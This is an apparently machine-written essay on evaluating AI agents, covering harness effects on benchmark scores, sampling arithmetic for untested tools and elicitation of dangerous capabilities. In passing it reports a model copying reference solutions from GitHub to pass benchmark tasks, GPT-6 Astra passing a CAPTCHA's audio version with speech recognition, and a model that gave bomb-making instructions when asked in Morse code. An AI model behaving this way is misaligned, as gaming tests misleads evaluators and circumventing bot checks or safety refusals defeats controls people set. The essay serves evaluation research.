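Many professional programs, including office, drawing and engineering design software, are designed for a person using a mouse. An agent can use them through screenshots. The harness sends the model an image of the screen, the model returns click coordinates or keystrokes, and the harness carries these out and sends a new image. The agent has to find the right control, notice which object or mode is active, and tell from the image whether the action worked. A click a few pixels off may select the wrong part of a drawing without producing an error message.

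OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests this with 369 tasks in desktop software such as LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and a web browser. In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. By early 2026, the leading models had reached that human score on a corrected version of the benchmark. Most of the tasks are short, such as changing a setting or reformatting a document, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle several hours of work in an engineering program.

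OSWorld's tasks are also an imperfect test of using a screen. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 15% of them need only a command line, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in roughly another 30%. An agent can therefore raise its OSWorld score by writing better code, without getting better at reading a screen.

The same shortcut exists in professional work. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two chemical instruments, which chemists normally open in the manufacturer's software. One file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out the encoding and checked its decoding by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. It then measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The job took 19 minutes, and Claude did not use the manufacturer's software. This was a single routine sample,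 and the recorded totals made the decoding unusually easy to check.

Command-line skill can often replace screen skill, but that does not mean it transfers to using a screen. When a program has a scripting interface or readable files, an agent may never need to look at a window. When a program can only be operated through menus and a canvas, writing good Python does not help an agent tell which of two overlapping lines is selected. Knowledge of the field, such as how much sag is acceptable in a beam, should carry over because it does not depend on how the agent operates the program.

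A direct test would give the same agents the same jobs in one engineering program under three conditions: screen only, scripts only, and both. If agents succeed with scripts but fail with the screen, they understand the job and have trouble with the interface. If they fail at the same jobs with either one, they are more likely having trouble with the engineering.

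## How the software around a model changes its score

An agent may fail a job through a screen and succeed at it through scripts, although the model is the same. A benchmark score also depends on several things besides the model:

score = f(model, harness, tools, budget, tasks) + chance

The budget is the limit on time, tokens, money and reasoning effort. Evaluators can change the tools without changing the rest of the harness, for instance by cutting off internet access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark of software repairs, reports that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

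A larger reasoning budget can lower a score. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs.

A harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, which statisticians call an interaction. The choice of harness can then change how models rank, and evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every score. The best harness for one model also may not be the best for another.

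### Telling a harness effect from chance

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each model attempted 15 tasks once in each harness. The largest difference was for a model that completed 10 tasks (a success rate of 0.667) in one harness and 6 (0.400) in another.

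The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

The standard error here is √(0.0148 + 0.0160) ≈ 0.176, so the swing of 0.267 is about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 before ruling out chance. The swing was also the largest of 18 possible differences (six pairs of harnesses for each of three models), and the largest of 18 will often look large even when no harness has any effect.

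The formula doesn't account for every harness having run the same tasks, but correcting for this still doesn't make the result statistically significant. In the clearest possible case, four tasks would have gone from success to failure and none the other way. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one combination of model and harness twice without changing anything, and its success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That difference is half the size of the largest swing, so they treat their τ-bench figures as rough estimates. An evaluator needs about 400 tasks per harness, each run once, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points between success rates near 50%. Most of the comparisons below used fewer tasks.

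### The same models in different harnesses

The broadest comparison of current models is Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex. These are the shares of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that the Claude and GPT models solved:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
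|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in Pi. Each model attempted each task once, so by the formula above Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error and could be chance. GPT's lead in Pi is about 3.6 standard errors. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points from one harness to the other, or about 3 standard errors. This is strong evidence that the choice of harness affects the two models differently, although it is uncertain whether Claude is better in OpenHands.

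Much of the interaction came from how each harness handled failures. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image with the editor GIMP, and its script left GIMP waiting for input. Pi puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit command and finished the task in 11 minutes.

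GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which protected it from this problem. Kimi also tended to leave the new text out of its edit calls. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, which ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Ronacher saw newer Claude models add invalid fields to edits in Pi, so these errors may have contributed to Claude's low score.

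A developer's own harness was not reliably the best for its model. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never scored highest in Codex. The best harness changed between benchmarks for four of the five models, though some of these changes are probably due to chance. For example, GLM-5.3's best harness on Terminal-Bench 4 led by only one task. The exception was Kimi, which did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

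GPT solved fewer tasks in DeepSeek Harness than in Pi, even though it cost more per task ($19.94 versus $4.66).

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his predictions before collecting any data. He tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with up to three attempts at each question. The first harness used the ReAct loop of reasoning and tool calls. In the second, the model took turns as planner, actor and rater. In the third, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

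The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56% in the ReAct harness and 84% in the harness with a planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs stopped by a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when Claude fetched web pages. Questions that need web pages may be harder than average, so excluding those runs could inflate the scores of the harnesses the fault affected most. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

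The harnesses also differed in their tools. ReAct gave the model a browser to navigate, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor. Those two harnesses organise the work quite differently but helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so better access to search could explain most of the gap. Starace also turned reasoning off for all the models to save money, so the gaps could be different in normal use.

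### Why estimates of the harness's importance differ

Dan and colleagues found that the harness mainly affected cost. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Only Inkling's score changed much from one harness to another. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. But the harness did affect token use. Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent (2.6 million) as in Pi (1.3 million).

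Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They calculated that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

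The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with very similar published scores and built harnesses that ranged from one without retries or error recovery to one that checked every step and could undo mistakes. Dan and colleagues compared three complete, widely used harnesses on tasks that the models could nearly always solve, so a better harness could raise scores only slightly. No single ratio of harness variance to model variance will hold for agents in general.

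Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. If the three models were equally good, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 reversals. Li and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence of an interaction between model and harness.

Specialised harnesses can produce larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, which is built for repairing software, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. The leaderboard has since grown to 54 models and 13 harnesses, but many combinations are missing, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, could only partly separate the effects of models and harnesses.

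### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

There is evidence that a stronger model might need less help from its harness, because it can recover from errors on its own, but also that it might gain more from an elaborate harness that a weaker model cannot use properly.

Starace predicted that the gap between harnesses would shrink as models improved. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures exclude the runs affected by the fault. If those runs are counted as wrong, the gap has no steady trend on either set of questions.

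Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and a more elaborate one, OpenCode. On software repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, the advantage was largest for those of middling strength and almost disappeared for the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. By contrast, on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, a set of varied jobs that use existing code, OpenCode also helped only the stronger models.

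The results from Li and colleagues also depend on the benchmark. These are the differences between each model's best and worst scores in the four harnesses that all five models used:

| Model | TUA-Bench (general command-line work) | Terminal-Bench 4 (hard tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 points | 11 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 points | 27 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 points | 11 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 points | 6 points |
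| Kimi K3 | 14 points | 17 points |

On TUA-Bench, changing the harness affected the scores of the two strongest models least. On Terminal-Bench 4, it affected Claude's score most. It affected DeepSeek's score least, because DeepSeek solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in every harness.

How much a better harness raises a score depends partly on how often the model already succeeds. If the harness triples the odds of success, a model that solves 5% of the tasks would then solve 14%, one that solves 50% would solve 75%, and one that solves 95% would solve 98%. The gain is largest when the tasks are neither hopeless nor easy for the model. As models improve, the harness should therefore matter less on old benchmarks and more on tasks that models have only just become able to solve.

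That cannot explain why the strongest DeepSeek model gained almost nothing on software repairs, where it solved only a third of the tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that these repairs follow a fairly fixed procedure, and that developers may have trained their models on similar ones. A model that had already learned the procedure would gain little from a harness that supplies it.

On current evidence, stronger models depend less on the harness for familiar kinds of work, but not for every kind of work. The evidence on newer kinds is thin because Hu and colleagues compared the ten models on only 70 ProgramBench tasks and 54 GitTaskBench tasks, and Li and colleagues ran each task only once.

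### When a larger harness makes an agent worse

Hu and colleagues also added components one at a time to the simple harness and measured the change in the ProgramBench score:

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original | +5.9 | +4.5 |
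| Compression of the context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Helper agents with general roles, such as architecture design, also lowered both scores. Compression cut the text the models had to read by more than half, but probably also removed requirements they needed later.

In real use, developers also keep adding to a harness. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested how this affects an agent's performance on tasks it could already solve. They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office software and one of varied professional work. In separate tests, they added tools, skills or helper agents in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed. Agents first attempted each task at the stage where everything it required became available, then again at every later stage. The model and the required items stayed the same,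 and only the number of alternatives grew.

In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents failed some tasks that they had solved with a smaller harness. In the main examples, performance on earlier tasks fell in relative terms by 12.1% when tools were added, 13.8% when skills were added and 46.4% when helper agents were added. The project page gives the largest drop as 34.7%, so the figure for helper agents is uncertain. Success rates with helper agents were also very low. GPT-5 in Codex completed only 4.2% of the professional tasks with all the helpers available, and at that level losing one or two tasks can produce a large relative drop.

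Cutting the tools to a minimum did not help either. GPT-5 completed 26.0% of the office tasks with only the tools listed as necessary for each task and 30.2% with all of them, although it used almost three times as many tokens with the full set. The lists may have left out tools useful for looking things up or checking a result. Some extra tools apparently help, even though a long list of irrelevant ones hurts performance.

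The results for skills provide little evidence about newer models. GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills it was offered, while GPT-5.5 used 82% of them when it received only the relevant ones. A larger collection could therefore affect GPT-5.5 quite differently.

### What an evaluation should measure

Some evaluators run every model in the same simple harness. Epoch AI, for example, recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on SWE-bench Verified. This prevents a developer from gaining an advantage with better software, and it lets evaluators compare a new model with one they tested a year earlier. It also saves them the work of tuning the harness. A shared harness shows which model does better with the same help, but the result holds only for that harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 would be level with or slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra if OpenHands were the standard harness,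 but far behind if Pi were.

The shared harness has to leave the important work to the model. In ComtradeBench, a data-retrieval benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited, the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to do these jobs themselves and the grader checked the data, eight models' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1.

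For dangerous capabilities, the best performance anyone can get from a model matters more, because a determined user will try harnesses beyond the evaluator's first one. A low score in an untuned harness is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a harness based on Claude Code than in their own. After also correcting some grading errors, they declared the benchmark solved.

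Evaluators can always keep searching for better performance, and they rarely put the same effort into every model. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. According to Starace, METR treats its estimates as reasonable lower bounds.

Picking the highest of several scores also biases the result upward. If four harnesses are equally good and each score has a random error of about 4 points, the highest will on average be about 4 points too high. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Elicited scores are suited to questions about what a model could do for skilled users, and they can differ greatly from standard scores, as one model's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 do.

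A company choosing a coding assistant needs to evaluate the whole product, including its harness, default settings and price. Testing the product as deployed is the most direct way to do this, and it can reveal behaviour that a test of the model alone would miss. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Another harness, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue, and the model then used speech recognition to pass the audio version and completed the task. That run had the highest score, but a company might prefer an agent that stops and asks.

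A product's score does not separate the model's contribution from the harness's, and it may be out of date after the next update. Results like those from *EvoHarnessBench* are a reason to test a product again whenever its developer adds tools, even if the model has not changed.

### Should evaluators have to disclose the harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness. They propose that every score come with a Harness Card describing where the agent runs and with what limits, its tools, how the harness manages context, its rules for retries, what it records, how it checks results, and when it needs a person's permission. To compare models, evaluators would also have to run every model with the same harness, or run every model with each of two or more harnesses.

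They answer four objections, including the claim that better models will make the harness unimportant. They reply that developers have kept building more elaborate harnesses as models improved. This is weak evidence, since developers may be adding features for convenience or safety. The results on ProgramBench and the harder GAIA questions are better evidence for their conclusion.

A second objection is that a standard harness would solve the problem without extra reporting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a standard harness as one valid method, but note that its design will suit some models better than others. Readers would still need to know what it contains.

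Interactions between models and harnesses can be large enough to change a ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the reversals in their own grid, which prove little, and public leaderboards on which adding one search agent changed the order of two models. The 38-point shift between Claude and GPT is better evidence. However, competent harnesses can also produce the same result, as when Inkling came last on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with all three.

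A published score often serves as evidence about the model alone, so readers need to know what else contributed to it. The last objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial because people use them together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree, but only for products.

Disclosure is cheap, but testing every model in every harness is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. At that rate, testing five models in three harnesses would cost about $12,000 for a single run of each task and about $36,000 for three runs. A reasonable compromise is to require disclosure for every score, and testing in a second harness only for claims that one model is better than another.

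A useful card also has to give many more details of the harness than its name and version, including its time limits. In Li and colleagues' study, 34 runs were left waiting for commands that never finished because Pi had no time limit, whereas mini-swe-agent by default stops any command after 30 seconds. Such details let readers judge whether a comparison was fair, but someone has to run each model in the other's harness to find out what it would have scored there.

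## What results on tested tools show about untested ones

A fully documented score, with the harness and all its settings disclosed, still covers only the tools in the test. The breadth argument is a case against extending it to others:

1. Tools are too numerous, and change too often, for anyone to test them all.
2. Benchmarks mostly cover familiar tools whose results are easy to score.
3. Performance with the tested tools does not determine performance with the rest.
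4. So a benchmark score does not settle what a model can do with an arbitrary tool.

If "settle" means prove, the conclusion is hard to deny. How much it matters in practice depends on how well results with some tools predict results with others.

### How many tools there are, and how fast they change

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. AI agents helped write 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so the supply of tools depends less and less on human labour. Running one task with every tool would be expensive but possible. However, many tasks need several tools together, and the collected tools make about 16 billion pairs.

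The count overstates the variety of tools, since two thirds of them are for software development and other IT work. But the count also leaves out companies' private tools, and an agent with a browser or a command line can reach programs that no server lists. Even the public tools have no complete list. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions in the public MCP registry in August 2026, but the registry does not record which tools a server offers.

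The tools also change quickly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Some changes alter what the same call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a call that creates a GitHub repository and specifies only its name. Version 1.3 of GitHub's server makes the repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. A server's behaviour can change while its schema stays the same, so an evaluator who retests a tool only when its schema changes will miss some of these changes.

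Many old server versions no longer ran, so Liu and colleagues measured the effect on agents by having a language model rewrite 123 servers in the ways that developers do. GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7% on the rewritten servers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the loss. Because adding tools lengthens the tool list, some of the loss may come from longer lists, as in *EvoHarnessBench*, and not from unfamiliar tools. In either case, an agent's result on one version of a server only imperfectly predicts its result on the next.

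### What benchmarks leave out

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management work is 88% digital by the paper's estimate but supplied only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and supplied 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and supplied 0.7%.

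Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and a program can check the answers. Their data show the imbalance but not the reason for it. Benchmark designers may also be following demand, since software tools account for 90% of the downloads Stein tracked. The bias may matter little to a company that wants a coding agent, but an engineering firm has few relevant results to consult.

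Convenience probably plays a part, however. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, notes that automatic grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". An automatic grader can easily check whether a structural analysis ran, but an expert has to judge whether the engineer should trust the result.

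Some tests, such as *ScrambleToolBench* and those with esoteric languages, are exceptions because they deliberately use unfamiliar tools, but tools chosen for being unfamiliar are no more a random sample than popular ones.

### What twenty successes allow

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 tools at random from a large collection, gives a model one task with each, and sees it succeed every time. If the model would fail with a share q of the whole collection, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − q)^20. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

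(1 − q)^20 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The model might therefore fail with up to about 14% of the tools. In a collection the size of Stein's, that is nearly 25,000 tools. A single failure among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22%. Larger samples give tighter limits:

| Tools drawn at random, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
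| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The formula does not include the size of the collection. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 300 successes give the same limit for 10,000 tools as for 10 million. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about a very large collection without testing most of it, so the number of tools is a weaker obstacle than the breadth argument suggests.

If a model succeeds with all 20 tools in a test, we can be 95% confident that it fails with less than about 14% of all tools, but only if the 20 were drawn at random. Suppose a model always succeeds with the 70% of tools that resemble common ones and fails with half of the other 30%, so that it fails with 15% of all tools. A random draw of 20 would expose at least one failure 96% of the time. An evaluator who picks only from the familiar 70% will never see a failure, even after testing 2,000 tools. Success on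 such a sample therefore sets no upper limit on the model's failure rate across all tools.

Almost all benchmarks are non-random samples. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted for comparing methods, a process that involves nothing like a random draw.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and two models can differ significantly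 in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The wider intervals are valid only if the test questions represent the larger population, so they do not correct for a biased choice of questions.

An evaluator who samples tools at random must also decide whether to give every tool an equal chance or weight tools by how often people use them. The weighted sample is better for predicting everyday performance, but it will rarely include an obscure program that matters for a dangerous task. Even a 1% failure rate is an average over the collection, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether the model fails on a particular tool.

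### One number for general capability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on very different ones. If a general ability explains most scores, evaluators could measure it with familiar tools and use it to predict how well models will use untested ones. This is the best reply to the breadth argument, and substantial evidence supports it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assigned each model m one number for its capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, and the predicted score is

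score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope spreads the models' scores further apart. For example, GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65, and the older o1-mini has 2.16. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts 80% for GPT-5 and 36% for o1-mini.

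To fit the statistical model, software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They had 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because many models were tested on some of the same benchmarks, which link the other benchmarks together.

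On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. This is a fairly easy test, because the formula was fitted to data that included these scores. In a stricter test, Ho and colleagues used the capability numbers to predict METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete. The capability numbers explained 85% of the variance in those estimates, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

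Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used newer scores from a complete set of 96 model configurations. He withheld each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three underlying factors explained 81%. But release date and model size alone explained 46%. Much of the average's predictive power thus comes from newer models being better at almost everything, which is little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

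Other studies also found that a few factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, though its data came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions captured most of the variation among 84 models on 133 benchmarks.

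*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) comes closest to this question, because it covers agents and treats each pairing of a model with a harness separately. Its software predicted half of the scores of 16 such pairings on 54 measures from the other half. The typical error was 6.3 points out of 100, about half that of a simple baseline, but on at least one benchmark it was 22 points.

### Where the general number stops helping

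The formula predicts a model's score with a new tool from the model's capability number and the tool's difficulty and slope. The only way to estimate the difficulty and slope is to test some models with the tool. Until then, capability numbers predict which of two models will do better, but not whether either will succeed.

The formula can account for a wide spread of scores. The 88.4-point spread on the esoteric languages could reflect a steep slope, and the six agents ranked in close to the same order as on Terminal-Bench. It is a more serious problem when two models swap order between tools, because with positive slopes the formula always predicts a higher score for the model with the higher capability. This happens among unusual tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far above GPT-5.4 with scrambled tool names but well below it on the longest escape-room puzzles. GPT-5.4 tended to end episodes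 early, which may explain part of this, but no single capability number for each model can produce both results.

The differences between predicted and actual scores, called residuals, also follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies train for different things. An engineering program that an agent must operate through a screen could easily expose such a difference.

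The benchmarks in these studies are also a convenience sample, chosen because researchers ran them on many models, so specialised tools seldom appear. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that its method has not been tried on scientific simulators and cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile is unlike any other in the data. The common factor is good evidence about a new benchmark that resembles the existing ones. For an obscure tool, it gives a reasonable first guess, and a few direct tests should be enough to override it.

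### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model completes a task with a tool, it can do that task under those conditions. When it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misread a misleading prompt, or been run in a harness without a tool it needed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A single success or failure is not enough to show whether a model meets that definition.

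The strength of each kind of evidence depends on how likely a model with the ability is to pass the test and how likely a model without it is to pass anyway. The table assumes that the evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the ability.

| Test | Passes with the ability | Passes without it | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
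| Strong elicitation | 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| Weak elicitation | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Weak elicitation, with a way to cheat | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

With weak elicitation, a pass is still nearly conclusive, while a fail only lowers the estimate from 50% to 41%. Repeating the test may not help, because if the harness lacks a necessary program, the model will fail every attempt for the same reason. The last row shows that the asymmetry also depends on sound grading. If a model can copy a solution from the internet, as one did on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a pass is much weaker evidence.

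An agent can also fail a task it is capable of solving because its computing budget is too small. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve.

### Judging that a dangerous ability is absent

Several developers have committed to acting on such judgements. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their safety frameworks specify in advance abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that wants to release a model without those safeguards has to argue that the model lacks the ability, and the evidence is mostly the model's failures on tests.

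By the same sampling arithmetic, a model that fails with all 20 tools drawn at random might still succeed with 14% of the collection. A person planning an attack may need only one tool that works, which is another reason to measure the best performance anyone could obtain.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to elicit a model's capabilities, including giving it a command line or internet access, placing it in an agent harness, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would. It also recommends matching the elicitation to different kinds of attacker, since a lone novice and a well-funded group would get different results from the same model.

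The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise deception by the model, and match the abilities of potential misusers. Its examples include tools and harnesses. The code is voluntary, but the law behind it binds developers whether or not they sign. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

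The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators first do a trial run on two to five items, then tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items, and report results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. It also recommends that they record whether safeguards were on and read transcripts for refusals, which no robust method can yet prevent. Counting refusals as failures would have made seven of the models in ABLE look incapable.

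The split prevents evaluators from tuning to the test, but it leaves fewer items for the final measurement. A benchmark of 100 items would keep 20 to 30. If a model failed all 20, its true success rate on similar items could still be as high as 14%, or 9.5% if it failed all 30. Ruling out a success rate above 1% would take 300 items in the final set alone. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more.

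The network's guidance also excludes agents and tool use, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers evaluators to other documents, including the US guidelines that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced as a draft in January 2026. None of this guidance shows how to prove that a model will fail with every available tool. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a model that provided bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Testers discovered this only after the model's release.

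### Held-out tools and fresh tests

Keeping some tools secret until the test prevents developers from training on them. Defense One (2026) reports that a voluntary NIST programme gives models data they have not seen, initially for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same approach would work for tools, but it would not correct biased selection. If evaluators hold out 20 tools chosen for convenience, they learn only about tools of that kind. A better design would divide the known tools by field, draw some at random from each, and replace them after every round, since a tool's documentation may enter training data once people discuss the results.

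Generating tools during the test, as FuncBenchGen does, avoids the need to keep them secret and can supply any number of cases. The results then apply to the kinds of cases the generator tends to produce. *MCPEvol-Bench* used a language model to write its tasks and kept only those rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability. This filter removes broken tasks but may also remove hard ones that looked impossible. Generated tests are well suited to testing how a model handles one kind of change, but random samples of real tools are better for estimating how often it will fail in practice.

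### Safety margins and repeated tests

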